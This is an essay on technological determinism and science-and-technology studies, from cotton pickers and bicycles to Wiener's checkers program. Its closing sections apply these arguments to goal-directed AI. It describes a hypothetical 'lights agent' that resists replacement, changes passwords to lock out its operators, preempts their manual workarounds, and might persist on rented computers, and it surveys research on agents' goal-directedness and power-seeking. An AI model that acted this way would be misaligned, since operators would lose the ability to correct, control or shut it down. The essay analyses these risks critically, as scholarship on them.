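People often make a machine the subject of a sentence, as in "the mechanical cotton picker set off the Great Migration", the movement of millions of Black Americans out of the rural South. This habit, which critics complained of in Ellul, is called reification, a term from Marxist philosophy.

The sentence about the cotton picker gets the order of events wrong. More than a million Black Southerners had left before 1940, but International Harvester began selling a practical picker only in the 1940s. Northern factories had recruited Southern workers when the First World War cut off immigration from Europe. From 1933 the federal government paid landowners to plant less cotton, and many of them evicted tenants they no longer needed. Segregation and violence gave people reasons to leave throughout this period. Naming the machine as the cause leaves out the employers,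 officials and landowners, and the migrants' own decisions.

The word "technology" makes the habit easier. Before 1900, English speakers mostly talked about machines, inventions or the "mechanic arts", and "technology" meant the study of these. The 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had no entry for it. The modern meaning spread as people needed a name for things like railways, in which the locomotive is only a small part, alongside track, capital, a company, telegraphers and agreed time zones. If somebody claims that railway technology changed America, it is hard to tell which of these they mean, and several are people or agreements between people.

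This argument refutes the claim that technology acts, but it doesn't show that machines have no effects. A frost has no intentions, yet it can ruin a crop. Landowners who bought cotton pickers needed far fewer workers, and by the end of the 1960s machines picked nearly all American cotton. Nor does the argument show that anybody was in charge. Thousands of landowners each chose to buy a machine, and the region lost farm jobs as a result, though none of them had decided that it should.

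### Who decided what a working bicycle was?

The best-known case study in the field, in Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), is about bicycles. The paper used a method that sociologists had developed for science. The sociologist David Bloor had argued that scholars should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. If they look for social reasons why some physicists believed in N-rays, which don't exist, they should also look for social reasons why physicists believed in X-rays, which do. For machines, this means a historian can't explain a design's success by saying that it worked, because people at the time were still arguing about what counted as working.

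The pedals of the high-wheeled "Ordinary", later nicknamed the penny-farthing, turned the front wheel directly, so a wheel 1.3 metres across carried the rider about four metres with each turn. A bigger wheel made the bicycle faster but also meant the rider had further to fall. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* reports that some people saw the Ordinary as a macho machine and others saw it as a dangerous one. Women were not supposed to ride it. In 1885 a magazine assured a young lady that "the mere fact of riding a bicycle is not in itself sinful", and that she might be excused if she had no other way to get to church.

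Pinch and Bijker argue that something is a problem only if some social group sees it as one. While a design is unsettled, different groups see different uses, problems and merits in the same artefact. STS scholars call this interpretive flexibility. Makers respond with different designs. Bicycle makers, for example, produced the Xtraordinary in 1878, the Facile in 1879 and the Club Safety in 1885, all meant to be safer than the Ordinary. Later histories described a direct progression from the Ordinary to the modern low-wheeled bicycle and treated these models as amusing mistakes. But some of these models sold, while Lawson's Bicyclette, which those histories present as an important step, failed commercially.

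Dunlop and other promoters of the air tyre offered it as a cure for vibration, which was worst on small wheels. Sporting cyclists on high wheels didn't think vibration was a problem. Engineers expected the tyre to slip on muddy roads and go flat, and messenger boys laughed at how it looked. Then somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. Spectators laughed at that too, until it outpaced every rival, and soon no serious racer would use anything else. Racers and the public had accepted the tyre as the solution to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible.

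Pinch and Bijker use "closure" for the point at which groups stop seeing a problem and the design settles, even if the problem hasn't really been solved. The makers of the Facile bicycle tried to end the argument about safety by advertising "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its rider still sat high and too far forward. According to *The Social Construction of Technology*, design stops when the relevant groups accept that the artefact works for them. The low-wheeled safety bicycle took about nineteen years to reach that point.

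The bicycle case refutes the claim that design follows a single best path. As with the dairy manager's bottling lines, the best design depended on what people chose to measure. Pinch and Bijker point out that speed need not be a bicycle's most important quality, and that a race track is not much like a road.

Physical facts still limited the outcome, since people could choose a race as the test but not which tyre would win it. Van de Poel finds it striking that this model of technical change gives technical feasibility no independent role. The flexibility also ended. A buyer in 1900 who wanted something other than two wheels of similar size, a chain and air tyres had much less choice than a buyer in 1885, and most bicycles still have that design.

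### Missiles and machine tools

The guidance of nuclear missiles became more accurate with each generation. In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that this was not a natural or inevitable result of technical change, although we might expect harder engineering and higher stakes to leave less freedom.

The American armed services wanted different things from their missiles. The Air Force wanted to hit military targets, which requires great accuracy. The Navy meant its submarine missiles for targets such as cities, and according to APS's *Reviews* (1994), a collection of book reviews, it opposed greater accuracy. Hughes recounts that the staff of Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT chose problems that suited their skills, which meant pursuing accuracy, sometimes putting it ahead of reliability and cost. The guidance system for the MX missile existed before anyone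 had chosen the missile for development.

The Navy's guidance improved anyway, because the Navy wanted longer-range missiles. A guidance error that sends a missile off course by one part in a thousand makes it miss by 2 kilometres at a range of 2,000 kilometres, and by 4 kilometres at a range of 4,000. The Navy therefore had to halve the error each time it doubled the range to keep the miss distance the same. Airlines used related instruments, but they had enough accuracy for their purposes and preferred to spend money on reliability.

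The historian David Noble told a similar story about factories in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate cutting metal parts. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part while the machine recorded the movements so it could repeat them. In numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements from a drawing and gave them to the machine as numbers. The Air Force paid MIT to develop numerical control and later bought the machines for its contractors. Noble argued that managers also preferred numerical control because it moved control of the work from machinists to the office.

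There was also a technical reason for numerical control, which could cut complicated curves for aircraft that a machinist would struggle to produce by hand. This reason was much weaker for the simpler parts that most workshops made, so Noble's explanation is still necessary. He also found that managers didn't get everything they had hoped for, because they still needed skilled machinists to notice when a program was about to ruin a part.

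These histories refute the claim that technology has a fixed course, and Noble's is also evidence against the claim that technology's effects are fixed. Other such histories are weaker evidence against the older theories. Hughes retells Louis Hunter's study of American steamboats, in which Robert Fulton tried to use Hudson River boats, which had efficient engines and deep, narrow hulls, on the Mississippi. By 1818, boats with wide, shallow hulls and light engines that wasted fuel had replaced them, because the Mississippi was full of sandbars and wood was cheap. So no single steamboat design was best everywhere. Ellul had already accepted that methods differ with climate and resources, though he had not allowed for two armed services of the same country disagreeing over whether accuracy was worth having.

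A determinist could answer that the Navy eventually changed its mind. Its Trident II missile, which entered service in 1990, was accurate enough to threaten missile silos. This suggests that rivals tend to develop similar weapons. But as with the atomic bomb, the pressure came from rivalry, not the engineering.

### Users have their own ideas

Even after a design has settled, people may use it in ways its makers never considered. Pinch describes how Jewish communities build an eruv, a symbolic boundary within which observant Jews may carry things on the Sabbath. A rabbi told him that it needs a continuous wire, with columns at certain intervals to stand for gates. Most towns are already surrounded by telephone poles and power lines, which the builders can adapt.

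Some American farmers found new uses for their cars. They jacked up the back of a Model T Ford, ran a belt from a back wheel, and used the engine to saw wood or wash clothes. A few years earlier, other farmers had dug ditches across roads to keep cars out.

In the late 1970s, a group of California cyclists raced down dirt roads on old Schwinn frames, to which they added better gears, drum brakes and motorcycle brake levers. Cherrington treats the usual story that they invented the mountain bike as folklore, and remarks on how unquestioningly writers repeat it. The episode is better evidence that riders rebuilt their bicycles than that a few friends founded an industry.

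Such cases refute the claim that a technology's effects are fixed by its design. They show less about how much power users have. The eruv costs the electricity company almost nothing, and its builders had no say in where the poles went. The ditches didn't keep cars out for long. Most farmers stopped using their cars as engines when they could buy tractors and connect to the electricity supply. Users seem to have the most freedom when the owners of a system have no reason to mind what they do.

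### Who gains from calling it inevitable?

MacKenzie also studied the laser gyroscope. Older aircraft gyroscopes used a spinning wheel to detect turns, while the new kind compared two beams of light travelling in opposite directions around a closed path. According to Books & Culture, he concluded that the laser's dominance was largely a self-fulfilling prophecy. Firms that expected lasers to win invested in them and spent less on improving the wheel. Lasers then improved faster, which seemed to confirm the forecast. This is an example of performativity, the tendency of a description or prediction to help bring about what it describes.

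When two designs could both work, a shared belief about which will win may determine which one does. But a prediction can't make an impossible design work. If the whole industry had believed in perpetual motion, its money would have been wasted.

Some people also benefit from such beliefs. In *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, Dotson (2015) describes how powerful people in the mid-twentieth-century United States used the new word "agribusiness" to present large, centralised, industrial farms as the next stage of progress. This helped to justify policies that supported such farms, and popular histories later left the policies out. Dotson also describes a vicious circle. If citizens believe that technology sets its own course, they leave the decisions to the people who build it. They then have to adapt to whatever arrives, which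 makes the belief look true.

The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen similarly thought that even if technology doesn't drive history, there are real consequences when influential people believe it does. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes them on this.

Hess (2015), in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, agrees with much of this but thinks beliefs explain too little by themselves. Dotson had also discussed "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can show they will cause serious harm. Hess argues that this view is influential because large corporations and conservative donors spent years building think tanks and other organisations to oppose regulation. If so, persuading citizens that nothing is inevitable won't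 be enough, because those organisations will still exist.

This argument weakens the use of confident forecasts that came true as evidence that technology follows a fixed course. It doesn't show that any particular forecast is false. A coal merchant who predicts a cold winter will sell more coal if people believe the prediction, and the winter may still be cold.

### Were the determinists really determinists?

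The political scientist Bruce Bimber examined what people had meant by technological determinism, and found three different ideas:

- **Nomological:** technology drives social change according to laws, whatever people happen to want.
- **Normative:** people have come to judge technology only by standards such as efficiency, so other values no longer affect decisions.
- **Unintended consequences:** technology has effects that nobody foresaw and that people can't fully control.

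Bimber thought that only the nomological idea should be called technological determinism, and that many supposedly determinist texts didn't contain it. Leslie White comes close to it with his layers and his formula. But Dotson places Ellul and Winner in the normative group and thinks that critics have often mislabelled them as determinists.

The label matters because the case studies are much stronger evidence against the nomological idea than against the normative one. If technical change followed laws regardless of what people wanted, the Navy's wishes should have made no difference. Ellul could accept that people might have chosen differently, because his complaint was that they now consider only efficiency. The Navy isn't a good counterexample to that, since it was trying to be efficient at something else. To refute the normative idea, a historian would have to show that people regularly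 put other values ahead of efficiency. The British Parliament's protection of medieval boundaries is one case, but we would need many more to know whether it was typical.

### Winner's reply

In 1993 Winner published *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, a reply to the social constructivists, who explain an artefact by the groups that shaped it. He charged that they explained in great detail how a design had won and then lost interest in what it did to people. He also asked who decides which social groups are relevant. A historian who looks for the groups that shaped a machine may miss the people who had no say in it.

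An example from Winner's earlier work shows why this matters. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester and bred tougher tomatoes to survive it. The machines were expensive and suited large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s, according to one estimate, the industry had lost 32,000 jobs. Farm workers had no part in the design, so a history of how engineers and growers agreed on a good harvester might hardly mention them.

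The complaint about missing groups is a little unfair to Pinch and Bijker. They included women, and even the "anti-cyclists" who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels. But including a group in the history doesn't mean it had influence over the design. The anti-cyclists had a view of the bicycle, but no manufacturer had any reason to build one that would please them. *The Social Construction of Technology* accepts that the approach needs to say more about power, and borrows ideas from political economy and the sociology of organisations to do so.

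Winner also objected that constructivists took no position on whether the results were good or bad. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* replies that leading constructivists, including Bijker, were already turning to practical problems. It leaves open what political conclusions their case studies can support.

Winner's complaint about consequences is the stronger one. Even if the harvester could have been different, or the state could have helped the workers, the workers still lost their jobs to the machine that the growers bought. As Hess explains, Winner agreed that determinists were wrong to explain history by a single cause and to treat technology as if it came from outside society. He only asked scholars to keep studying the effects of technology when they rejected these mistakes.

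### Young systems and old ones

In *Technological momentum* (1994), Hughes argued that constructivists explain young technological systems well, while determinists do better with mature ones. Society shapes a system most while it is young and small. As the system grows, it becomes harder to change and has more influence on the society around it. Martin, reviewing the book in which the essay appeared, places the idea of momentum between the two positions.

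Hughes's examples include a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. During the First World War, the American government began building it to power factories that would make nitrogen compounds for explosives. The war ended before the dam was ready, and the country no longer needed so much nitrogen. People argued for years about what to do with the very large dam, and some planners saw it as the first of many that could bring electricity to a poor region. In 1933 it became part of the new Tennessee Valley Authority.

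Physical infrastructure is only part of why technological systems keep going. Universities, for example, train power engineers whose skills are worth most if the power system continues.

Momentum is hard to measure, which makes it too easy to use as an explanation. We can say that a system that resisted change had a lot of momentum and that one that changed had lost some. The American electricity industry looked firmly settled in 1970, but its growth slowed within a few years. The idea is a useful rough guide to where change will be difficult, but we can't use it to predict how much effort will be enough.

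The difference between young and old systems creates a practical problem, which van de Poel takes from David Collingridge. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it has become part of so much else that change is very difficult. Town planners in 1900 could have kept shops and houses close together, but they couldn't have known what cars would do to cities. Planners in 1960 knew, but by then millions of people lived a long drive from work. Van de Poel suggests delaying a technology's entrenchment and treating the time before it as an experiment.

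### What remains of autonomous technology?

The claim that technology acts does not survive, and the claim that it follows a fixed course survives only in weaker forms. For instance, Heilbroner is still right that people can't build something before they have the knowledge and skills for it. Defenders of a limited determinism also argue that military and economic competition narrows the choices a society can realistically make. As for fixed effects, people may be free to use a mature system in several ways but have little chance to live without it.

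STS has done much less to refute Winner's broader thesis that technology as a whole develops beyond effective human direction. Its case studies usually follow one artefact at a time and show that particular people directed particular parts, but this doesn't show that anybody directed the overall result. For example, a historian can find out who chose each of numerical control, the tomato harvester and the cotton picker, but nobody was in a position to choose how much manual work there would be in the United States once all three were in use.

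Reverse adaptation survives too, and Muscle Shoals is a good example. The government built the dam to make explosives, and when it no longer needed them, people looked for a purpose to suit the dam.

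## Which of those answers fail against goal-directed systems?

Several of the answers that STS scholars gave to Ellul depend on machines doing nothing until somebody operates them. This is true of most machines in the STS case studies, such as the tomato harvester, which stays in its shed until somebody drives it out. Those answers lose force against a machine that selects its own actions by their expected results. Two men who understood such machines argued about their dangers in *Science* in 1960, long before STS became a field.

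### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people took the saying to mean that a machine must always remain under its makers' control, and so they dismissed Samuel Butler's fears.

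Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers on an IBM computer. Such a program scores each possible move by adding up features such as pieces gained and mobility, each multiplied by a weight, and plays the move with the highest total. Suppose one move wins a piece but loses three units of mobility, and another wins no piece but gains two units. If a piece has a weight of 10 and mobility a weight of 1, the first move scores 7 and the second scores 2. If the weight of a piece falls to 4, the scores are 1 and 2, so the program plays the second move instead.

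A learning program adjusts the weights itself. It stops playing from time to time and uses the record of past games to work out which weights best fit the games that ended in wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat the person who had written it, though it was still clumsy at finishing off an opponent.

He drew two warnings from this. One was that a machine may act so fast that people can understand what it does only after it has finished, when it is too late to stop it. An off switch is little help to somebody who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient can't stand, because the body sends no information about its own position.

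Wiener's other warning was that people might give a machine the wrong purpose. He thought armies might use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also recalled "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

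Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in September with an article he called a refutation. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". Apart from occasional malfunctions, he argued, nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from those by rules the programmer supplied. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe in magic or believe that people have no wills either.

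He held this view for the rest of his career. In comments he drafted on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s, Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and Wiener's followers of blaming computers for human failings. But he praised the earlier paper, in which Wiener had said that machines were dangerous because they were "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because they had any independent will. Samuel thought this was still true in 1981.

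### Harm without a will

The sentence Samuel praised describes the bottle factory well. The owner wrote down a purpose that left out whether anyone would buy the bottles, and the machinery carried it out and bankrupted the owner, even though the factory has no will. Wiener hadn't claimed in 1960 that machines have wills, so Samuel could be right that they don't without having answered him.

Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are also very close to what Bostrom later called instrumental goals. The lights agent has a reason to prevent its own replacement because its programmer told it to choose whichever plan is most likely to keep the lights on. In Samuel's terms, preventing the replacement is a subsidiary intention that the agent derived by following the programmer's rules. Everything the agent did follows from what was put into it, but the operators still can't get into their own control system.

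The axioms of geometry in a sense contain all its theorems, but the people who write down the axioms may need centuries to find the theorems. Similarly, Samuel gave his program a method for choosing moves. If he had given it the moves themselves, it could hardly have beaten him.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made much the same criticism of Samuel. Winner quotes him as saying that even if a computer does only what its instructions specify, the programmer may not fully know what will follow. Minsky inferred that the programmer is not fully responsible for the results and does not deserve full credit for them. Winner suspected that Minsky expected only good surprises, such as better checkers. He asked what would stop an incomprehensible program from "developing a lethal edge", and thought the programmer certainly couldn't.

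Winner may have misjudged Minsky's mood. The journalist Darrach (1970) quotes Minsky as saying that people's limited minds might be unable to control such powerful machines, though Minsky later complained that the article had misquoted him. In any case, Minsky's inference about responsibility seems too generous, because someone who releases a program knowing that nobody can predict it is responsible for releasing it.

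A program is dangerous when it has a badly specified goal, can find plans its makers did not foresee, and can carry them out in the world. Unpredictability alone isn't enough. Samuel's program surprised him but did no harm, because it could only move pieces on a board.

Samuel's reply is a good answer to people who expect a machine to suddenly develop desires of its own. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many treated AI as a kind of person. Some defined the dangerous machine as a sentient one, and one assumed that an AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. Omohundro's chess robot can try to avoid being unplugged without any such awareness, because it only has to predict that it will play no chess while it is off.

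### Changing the goal

In 1835 Edgar Allan Poe went to see the "Chess Player", a mechanical man that played a respectable game against members of the public. Winner recounts that Poe correctly concluded there was a person inside, although his decisive argument was a bad one. He thought a real machine would always win, and this one sometimes lost. Critics of reification treat technology in much the same way. When a machine seems to act, they look for the people behind it, and in the case of the cotton picker they found landowners and officials.

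No one inside Samuel's checkers program chose its moves, but a sceptic can still check whether the program had a goal by changing what counts as winning. Suppose Samuel reversed the rule, so that the program won by losing all its pieces, as in giveaway checkers. Once it had relearned its weights, it would start offering its pieces to its opponent. If he restored the old rule, it would go back to defending them. If he kept the rule but blocked the program's usual opening, it would look for another way to win. An observer who knew the goal could predict the direction of all these changes without reading the program.

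Nobody can do this with technique in Ellul's sense, because its goal isn't stored anywhere. A government can tax fuel or break up a monopoly and then watch what engineers and managers do differently, but this confirms that the behaviour was theirs. In *The autonomy of technology*, Joseph Pitt (1987) argued against Ellul that it is fundamentally wrong to talk of technology as autonomous. He may be right about technology in general, but the lights agent is a particular system with an owner, an address and a goal that somebody typed in.

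Critics of reification also have a political worry. The New Atlantis quotes the historian Leo Marx, who warned that treating machines as causes diverts attention from the human relations behind an upheaval. That danger remains with AI, since a power company whose agent locked out its operators would want everyone to blame the agent. But we can blame the company without denying that the agent acted. When a dog bites a child, a court can hold the owner liable though everyone agrees that the dog bit the child, and the neighbours will still want to know what provokes the dog.

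### The step nobody chose

Melman claims that people are captives only of other people. Winner traces a version of this claim to Karl Marx, who wrote that if a worker's product confronts him as an alien power, this can only be because it belongs to another person. In *Capital*, the factory is a mechanical monster, but it has a master who owns and profits from it. *Critical Constructivism* describes Marx's capitalist as himself an agent of anonymous structures, driven by the market and by the workers' resistance. But these pressures still come from people, namely competitors, customers and workers.

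Investigators can usually find a person at each step, even in a vast bureaucracy. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the trains that took Jews to the death camps, argued that he was only a small cog. The court convicted him. Winner feared that complex organisations give everyone in them such excuses, because people close to the act blame their orders and people far from it say they did not know. But the excuses are bad, because somebody at each step could have refused.

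If the lights agent changes the passwords, investigators will find the manager who bought the system and the programmer who wrote down its goal, but nobody who decided to change the passwords. No one at that step could have refused, warned the operators or resigned, as an employee of Insull's company could have. Melman wanted citizens to identify the officials in charge because officials can change course under pressure. In this case, the officials may agree that the agent should give back control but be unable to make it do so.

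Melman's claim fails only once people can no longer switch the agent off. Until then his advice still works, including before the agent is installed, when people choose its goal and decide what it can access.

### Users who face an opponent that learns

Most machines leave users free to find new uses for them, or ways around them, because the machines don't adapt to what users do. Farmers could saw wood with a Model T Ford, for example. Wiener saw that users lose some of this freedom with a learning program. A trick that beats a fixed program works every time, but one that beats a learning program may fail once the program has learned from the games it lost. He pointed out that great commanders also study their opponents. Napoleon fought the Austrians in Italy knowing how rigid their general, Wurmser, was.

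Suppose some operators who distrust the lights agent telephone the substations at night and have staff switch the lines by hand. An ordinary control system would only record the changes. The agent could detect the pattern, conclude that the manual switching raised the risk of a blackout, and lock the switches before the next evening. If it could predict the operators' plan from their earlier behaviour, it might lock the switches before the first call.

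Companies also respond to troublesome users. When customers bypassed their electricity meters, utilities fitted seals and sent out inspectors. But somebody had to notice the theft first, and an inspector might be slow, sympathetic or open to a bribe. The agent can notice and respond without relying on anyone like that.

Users can learn too, so they aren't necessarily helpless. Spammers have been getting past filters that learn for more than twenty years. The agent also has no reason to respond unless users' behaviour affects its goal. It wouldn't object to an eruv on its poles if the wire didn't endanger the supply. STS found that users are freest when a system's owners have no reason to mind what users do, and this still applies when the agent takes the owners' place. An agent with a narrow goal might leave most activities alone, but many more would get in the way of one that could always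 use more computers to calculate pi.

### If everyone stopped cooperating

Winner proposed that people try refusing to repair technical systems that break down, which he called epistemological luddism. Watson explains in *Against the Megamachine* that Winner meant this as a way to study how far people depend on these systems. We can reverse the experiment to ask how far a system depends on people, and whether its behaviour would continue if everyone stopped cooperating with it.

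Many things that people call machines would stop at once. Winner became interested in his subject in December 1964, when Mario Savio, a student leader at Berkeley, told a crowd to put their bodies on the gears and levers and make the machine stop. The machine was the University of California. Police arrested about 800 protesters, students went on strike, and within a week the faculty had voted to support their main demands.

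The German army's mobilisation in August 1914 looked much harder to stop. It moved two million men on a fixed timetable, and one army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, with as many trains again for its supplies. When Kaiser Wilhelm II asked to turn the attack away from France, General Moltke told him that it couldn't be done, though Winner mentions evidence that it could. But the mobilisation depended on drivers, signalmen and soldiers following the timetable, and it would have ended that day if they had all gone home. The Kaiser's problem was that they wouldn't go home, and that a half-changed plan might leave him with an armed crowd and no supplies.

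The electricity examples come out differently from one another:

| | If everyone stopped cooperating | If somebody blocked its usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the American grid | Stops at once | People look for another route |
| A utility's lobbying | Stops at once | Managers look for another route |
| A backup generator already running | Runs until its fuel is gone | Does nothing new |
| The lights agent, on one computer in the control room | Stops when somebody cuts its power | Looks for another route among the switches it controls |
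| The lights agent, with a bank account and rented computers abroad | Might continue | Looks for another route, including new suppliers and contractors |

The existing turbines might spin for a while after everybody walked out, but nobody would order new ones, sell appliances or lobby a regulator. The same happens to technique in general, because it exists only as people practise it. But an agent with its own access to money and computers might treat the operators' refusal as an obstacle. It could hire a contractor who had never heard of the dispute.

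The three rebuttals are weakest against a system that can both pursue aims and continue without human help, so both columns of the table matter. The generator, like a boulder rolling downhill, continues for a time without anyone's help but pursues nothing. The utility pursues its aims with great ingenuity, but only through its staff.

The test doesn't measure how hard a system is to stop in practice, because people rarely all stop at once. Heystee uses Ellul to argue that out-of-control machines are already a present reality, and somebody who has to earn a living may see little difference between a system that would stop if everybody left and one that wouldn't. But the two call for different kinds of action, because persuading people would be enough to stop technique, however difficult that is, while an agent of the last kind might keep going even after everyone at the company had been persuaded.

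### Is the goal only in the eye of the observer?

STS scholars could reply that people attribute goals to machines rather than finding goals inside them. Saying that the lights agent is trying to stay in charge is an interpretation, and others might blame the same events on a faulty access program.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted that ascribing goals is a kind of interpretation. He distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We can calculate the behaviour of its circuits, read its program and work out what it will do if nothing breaks, or assume that it wants to win and ask which move would be best. He called the last of these the intentional stance, and it is often the only practical way to predict what a good chess program will do. We can also take this stance towards a lectern and say that it wants to stay where it is, but this predicts nothing that we didn't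 already know.

So some interpretations are much more useful than others, and the giveaway checkers experiment can show which. The reply is still partly right, because the same behaviour usually fits several goals. An agent that resists replacement might be trying to keep the lights on, keep the number in the blackout report low, or win approval from the manager who reads the report. We could not tell these goals apart until something like a broken counter caused the report to show no blackouts during a real one. Anyone who claims that a system has a particular goal should therefore be able to name a situation in which a different goal would lead to different behaviour.

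The reply doesn't help the operators, who can't get into the control system whichever description is correct. Interpretations of the bicycle changed its design because makers listened to riders. Interpretations of the lights agent may affect whether people buy it or how they build the next one, but the switches stay locked even if people call its behaviour a fault.

### Actor-network theory

Some STS scholars would say that they never treated machines as passive. Actor-network theory, which Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed in the 1980s, counts anything that makes a difference to what happens as an actor, human or not. Latour's example was a hotel manager who wanted guests to leave their keys at the desk. Asking them and putting up a sign didn't work well, but most guests were glad to hand in their keys once the manager attached a heavy metal weight to each one. Callon studied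 a plan to farm scallops in a French bay, which depended on larvae attaching themselves to collectors. The plan failed after later larvae did not attach and fishermen took the scallops the researchers were protecting.

This fully answers the claim that STS as a whole ignores what machines do. The reification rebuttal comes from other parts of the field, and actor-network theorists can drop it without losing anything.

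But their definition of an actor is so broad that it includes the key weight, the larvae and the lights agent. If the guests started unscrewing the weights, the manager would have to find another solution, whereas the agent could find one itself if the operators got around its locks. An actor-network theorist could describe this difference in detail after it happened, but the definition gives no reason to expect it. We would expect it if we knew that the agent chose its actions by their effect on a goal.

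The theory is more helpful for working out where people could intervene, because it directs attention to everything that has to stay in place for an actor to have any effect. For the lights agent, this includes passwords, network cables, a contract with a computing company and a bank that accepts its payments.

### Dependence on power, chips and repair

The list also suggests a more serious objection, that no AI agent could survive the experiment in which everyone on Earth stops cooperating. People have to fuel the power stations, make the chips and replace the parts that fail. In 2024 Meta's engineers reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training an AI model on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but it can't replace a dead chip. Bareis and colleagues found that papers on existential risk seldom considered such infrastructure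 or people's role in maintaining it.

This answer succeeds against the idea that an agent could discard humanity soon after escaping its operators. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in the care of a vast Machine, and one of them says that "if it could work without us, it would let us die." It can't work without them, because when the apparatus that repairs it breaks down, nobody remembers how to mend it, and the Machine stops. The inhabitants, who by then can't live without the Machine, die too.

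Dependence on people doesn't guarantee obedience to them, though. Wiener thought that nothing could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. He imagined a Greek philosopher who was enslaved by a less intelligent Roman and came to direct his master's actions, while still needing him for food and shelter. An agent that needs people likewise has a reason to keep them cooperating, whether by paying its bills on time, being useful, or hiding what it is doing. A technician who replaces a part in a rented data centre has no particular reason to know whose program runs there.

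The dependence therefore helps only to the extent that the people who supply the agent know something is wrong, agree to stop, and do so in time. A chip shortage might take years to affect an agent that could do its damage in an afternoon. The dependence would also shrink if robots took over more maintenance. Until then it gives people leverage, and operators would be wise to find out in advance who could cut off the agent's power.

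### Two kinds of bottle factory

The three rebuttals fail only if a system selects its actions by their expected effect on a goal. Wiener's bottle factory could be a simple system that runs every production line at full speed. It would ruin its owner, because he gave it the wrong instructions and found out too late. But it would do nothing when he came to switch it off, and a critic could fairly blame the whole disaster on the owner and the programmer. A factory that chose its actions by how many bottles they would produce might order more sand when supplies ran low, and would count being switched off as a loss of bottles. Both factories would leave the same unsold stock, so the owner couldn't use it to tell which kind he had.

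Many systems lie between the two. Samuel's program looked for new ways to win when an opponent blocked the old ones, so on the board it was goal-directed, and a critic would have been wrong to attribute its moves to Samuel. But it could consider only positions in checkers. It had no way to represent being turned off, so Samuel could turn off the computer mid-game without resistance.

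## Do today's AI systems behave like power-seeking agents?

A modern language model, unlike Samuel's checkers program, can read an email saying that another model will soon replace it. Developers turn language models into agents by giving them tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and letting them take many steps on their own. Since 2025 researchers have tested how such agents behave when somebody threatens or obstructs them, and in 2026 several agents attacked real computer systems.

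Harmful behaviour isn't always evidence for instrumental convergence. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to repair a broken web page, and the agent uses an administrator's password without permission. If it needed the password for the repair, it chose a harmful means to its assigned task. If it also saved the password for later, or took passwords whatever its task, it was seeking power as a general resource. Bostrom's thesis predicts this general power-seeking, so only that behaviour supports it directly. Using the password for the repair supports the weaker claim, on which the thesis depends, that agents work out steps nobody gave them.

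### How steadily do they pursue goals?

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use its full ability towards the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these causes by testing the parts of a task on their own. For example, a model may be able to average many readings from an imprecise instrument when estimating a height is its whole task, but take only two when the estimate is one step in a longer task. Most of the models in the study didn't use their full ability, though they are older than the agents that caused trouble in 2026.

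An agent can also reach a goal by habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore changes the agent's surroundings, gives it tasks with several goals, and compares its actions with the best possible ones. This is much like the giveaway checkers experiment. The paper also examines the model's internal states, which helps because the same behaviour can fit several goals.

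*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks how models fail, and borrows a standard formula from statistics:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose three agents should each order 100 tonnes of fuel, and each does the job four times:

| Orders in tonnes | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of the error |
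|---|---|---|---|
| 130, 130, 130, 130 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 70, 130, 70, 130 | 0 | 900 | 100 percent |
| 100, 160, 100, 160 | 900 | 900 | 50 percent |

The agent in the top row behaves as if it wanted extra fuel. The agent in the middle row makes errors of the same size but doesn't seem to want anything in particular. *The Hot Mess of AI* calls these errors incoherent. It reports that they make up a larger share of all errors as models reason and act for longer, and that smarter models are not consistently more coherent. It concludes that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal.

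This is a good reason to doubt that every failure comes from a hidden plan, especially since seizing power would probably take a long series of steps. But the incoherent share of error can rise even as the agent improves on both bias and variance. If bias² falls from 900 to 100 and variance falls from 900 to 300, the incoherent share rises from 50 to 75 percent. The formula also compares runs with each other, so an agent that persistently pursued a harmful aim in one run out of five would score as mostly incoherent.

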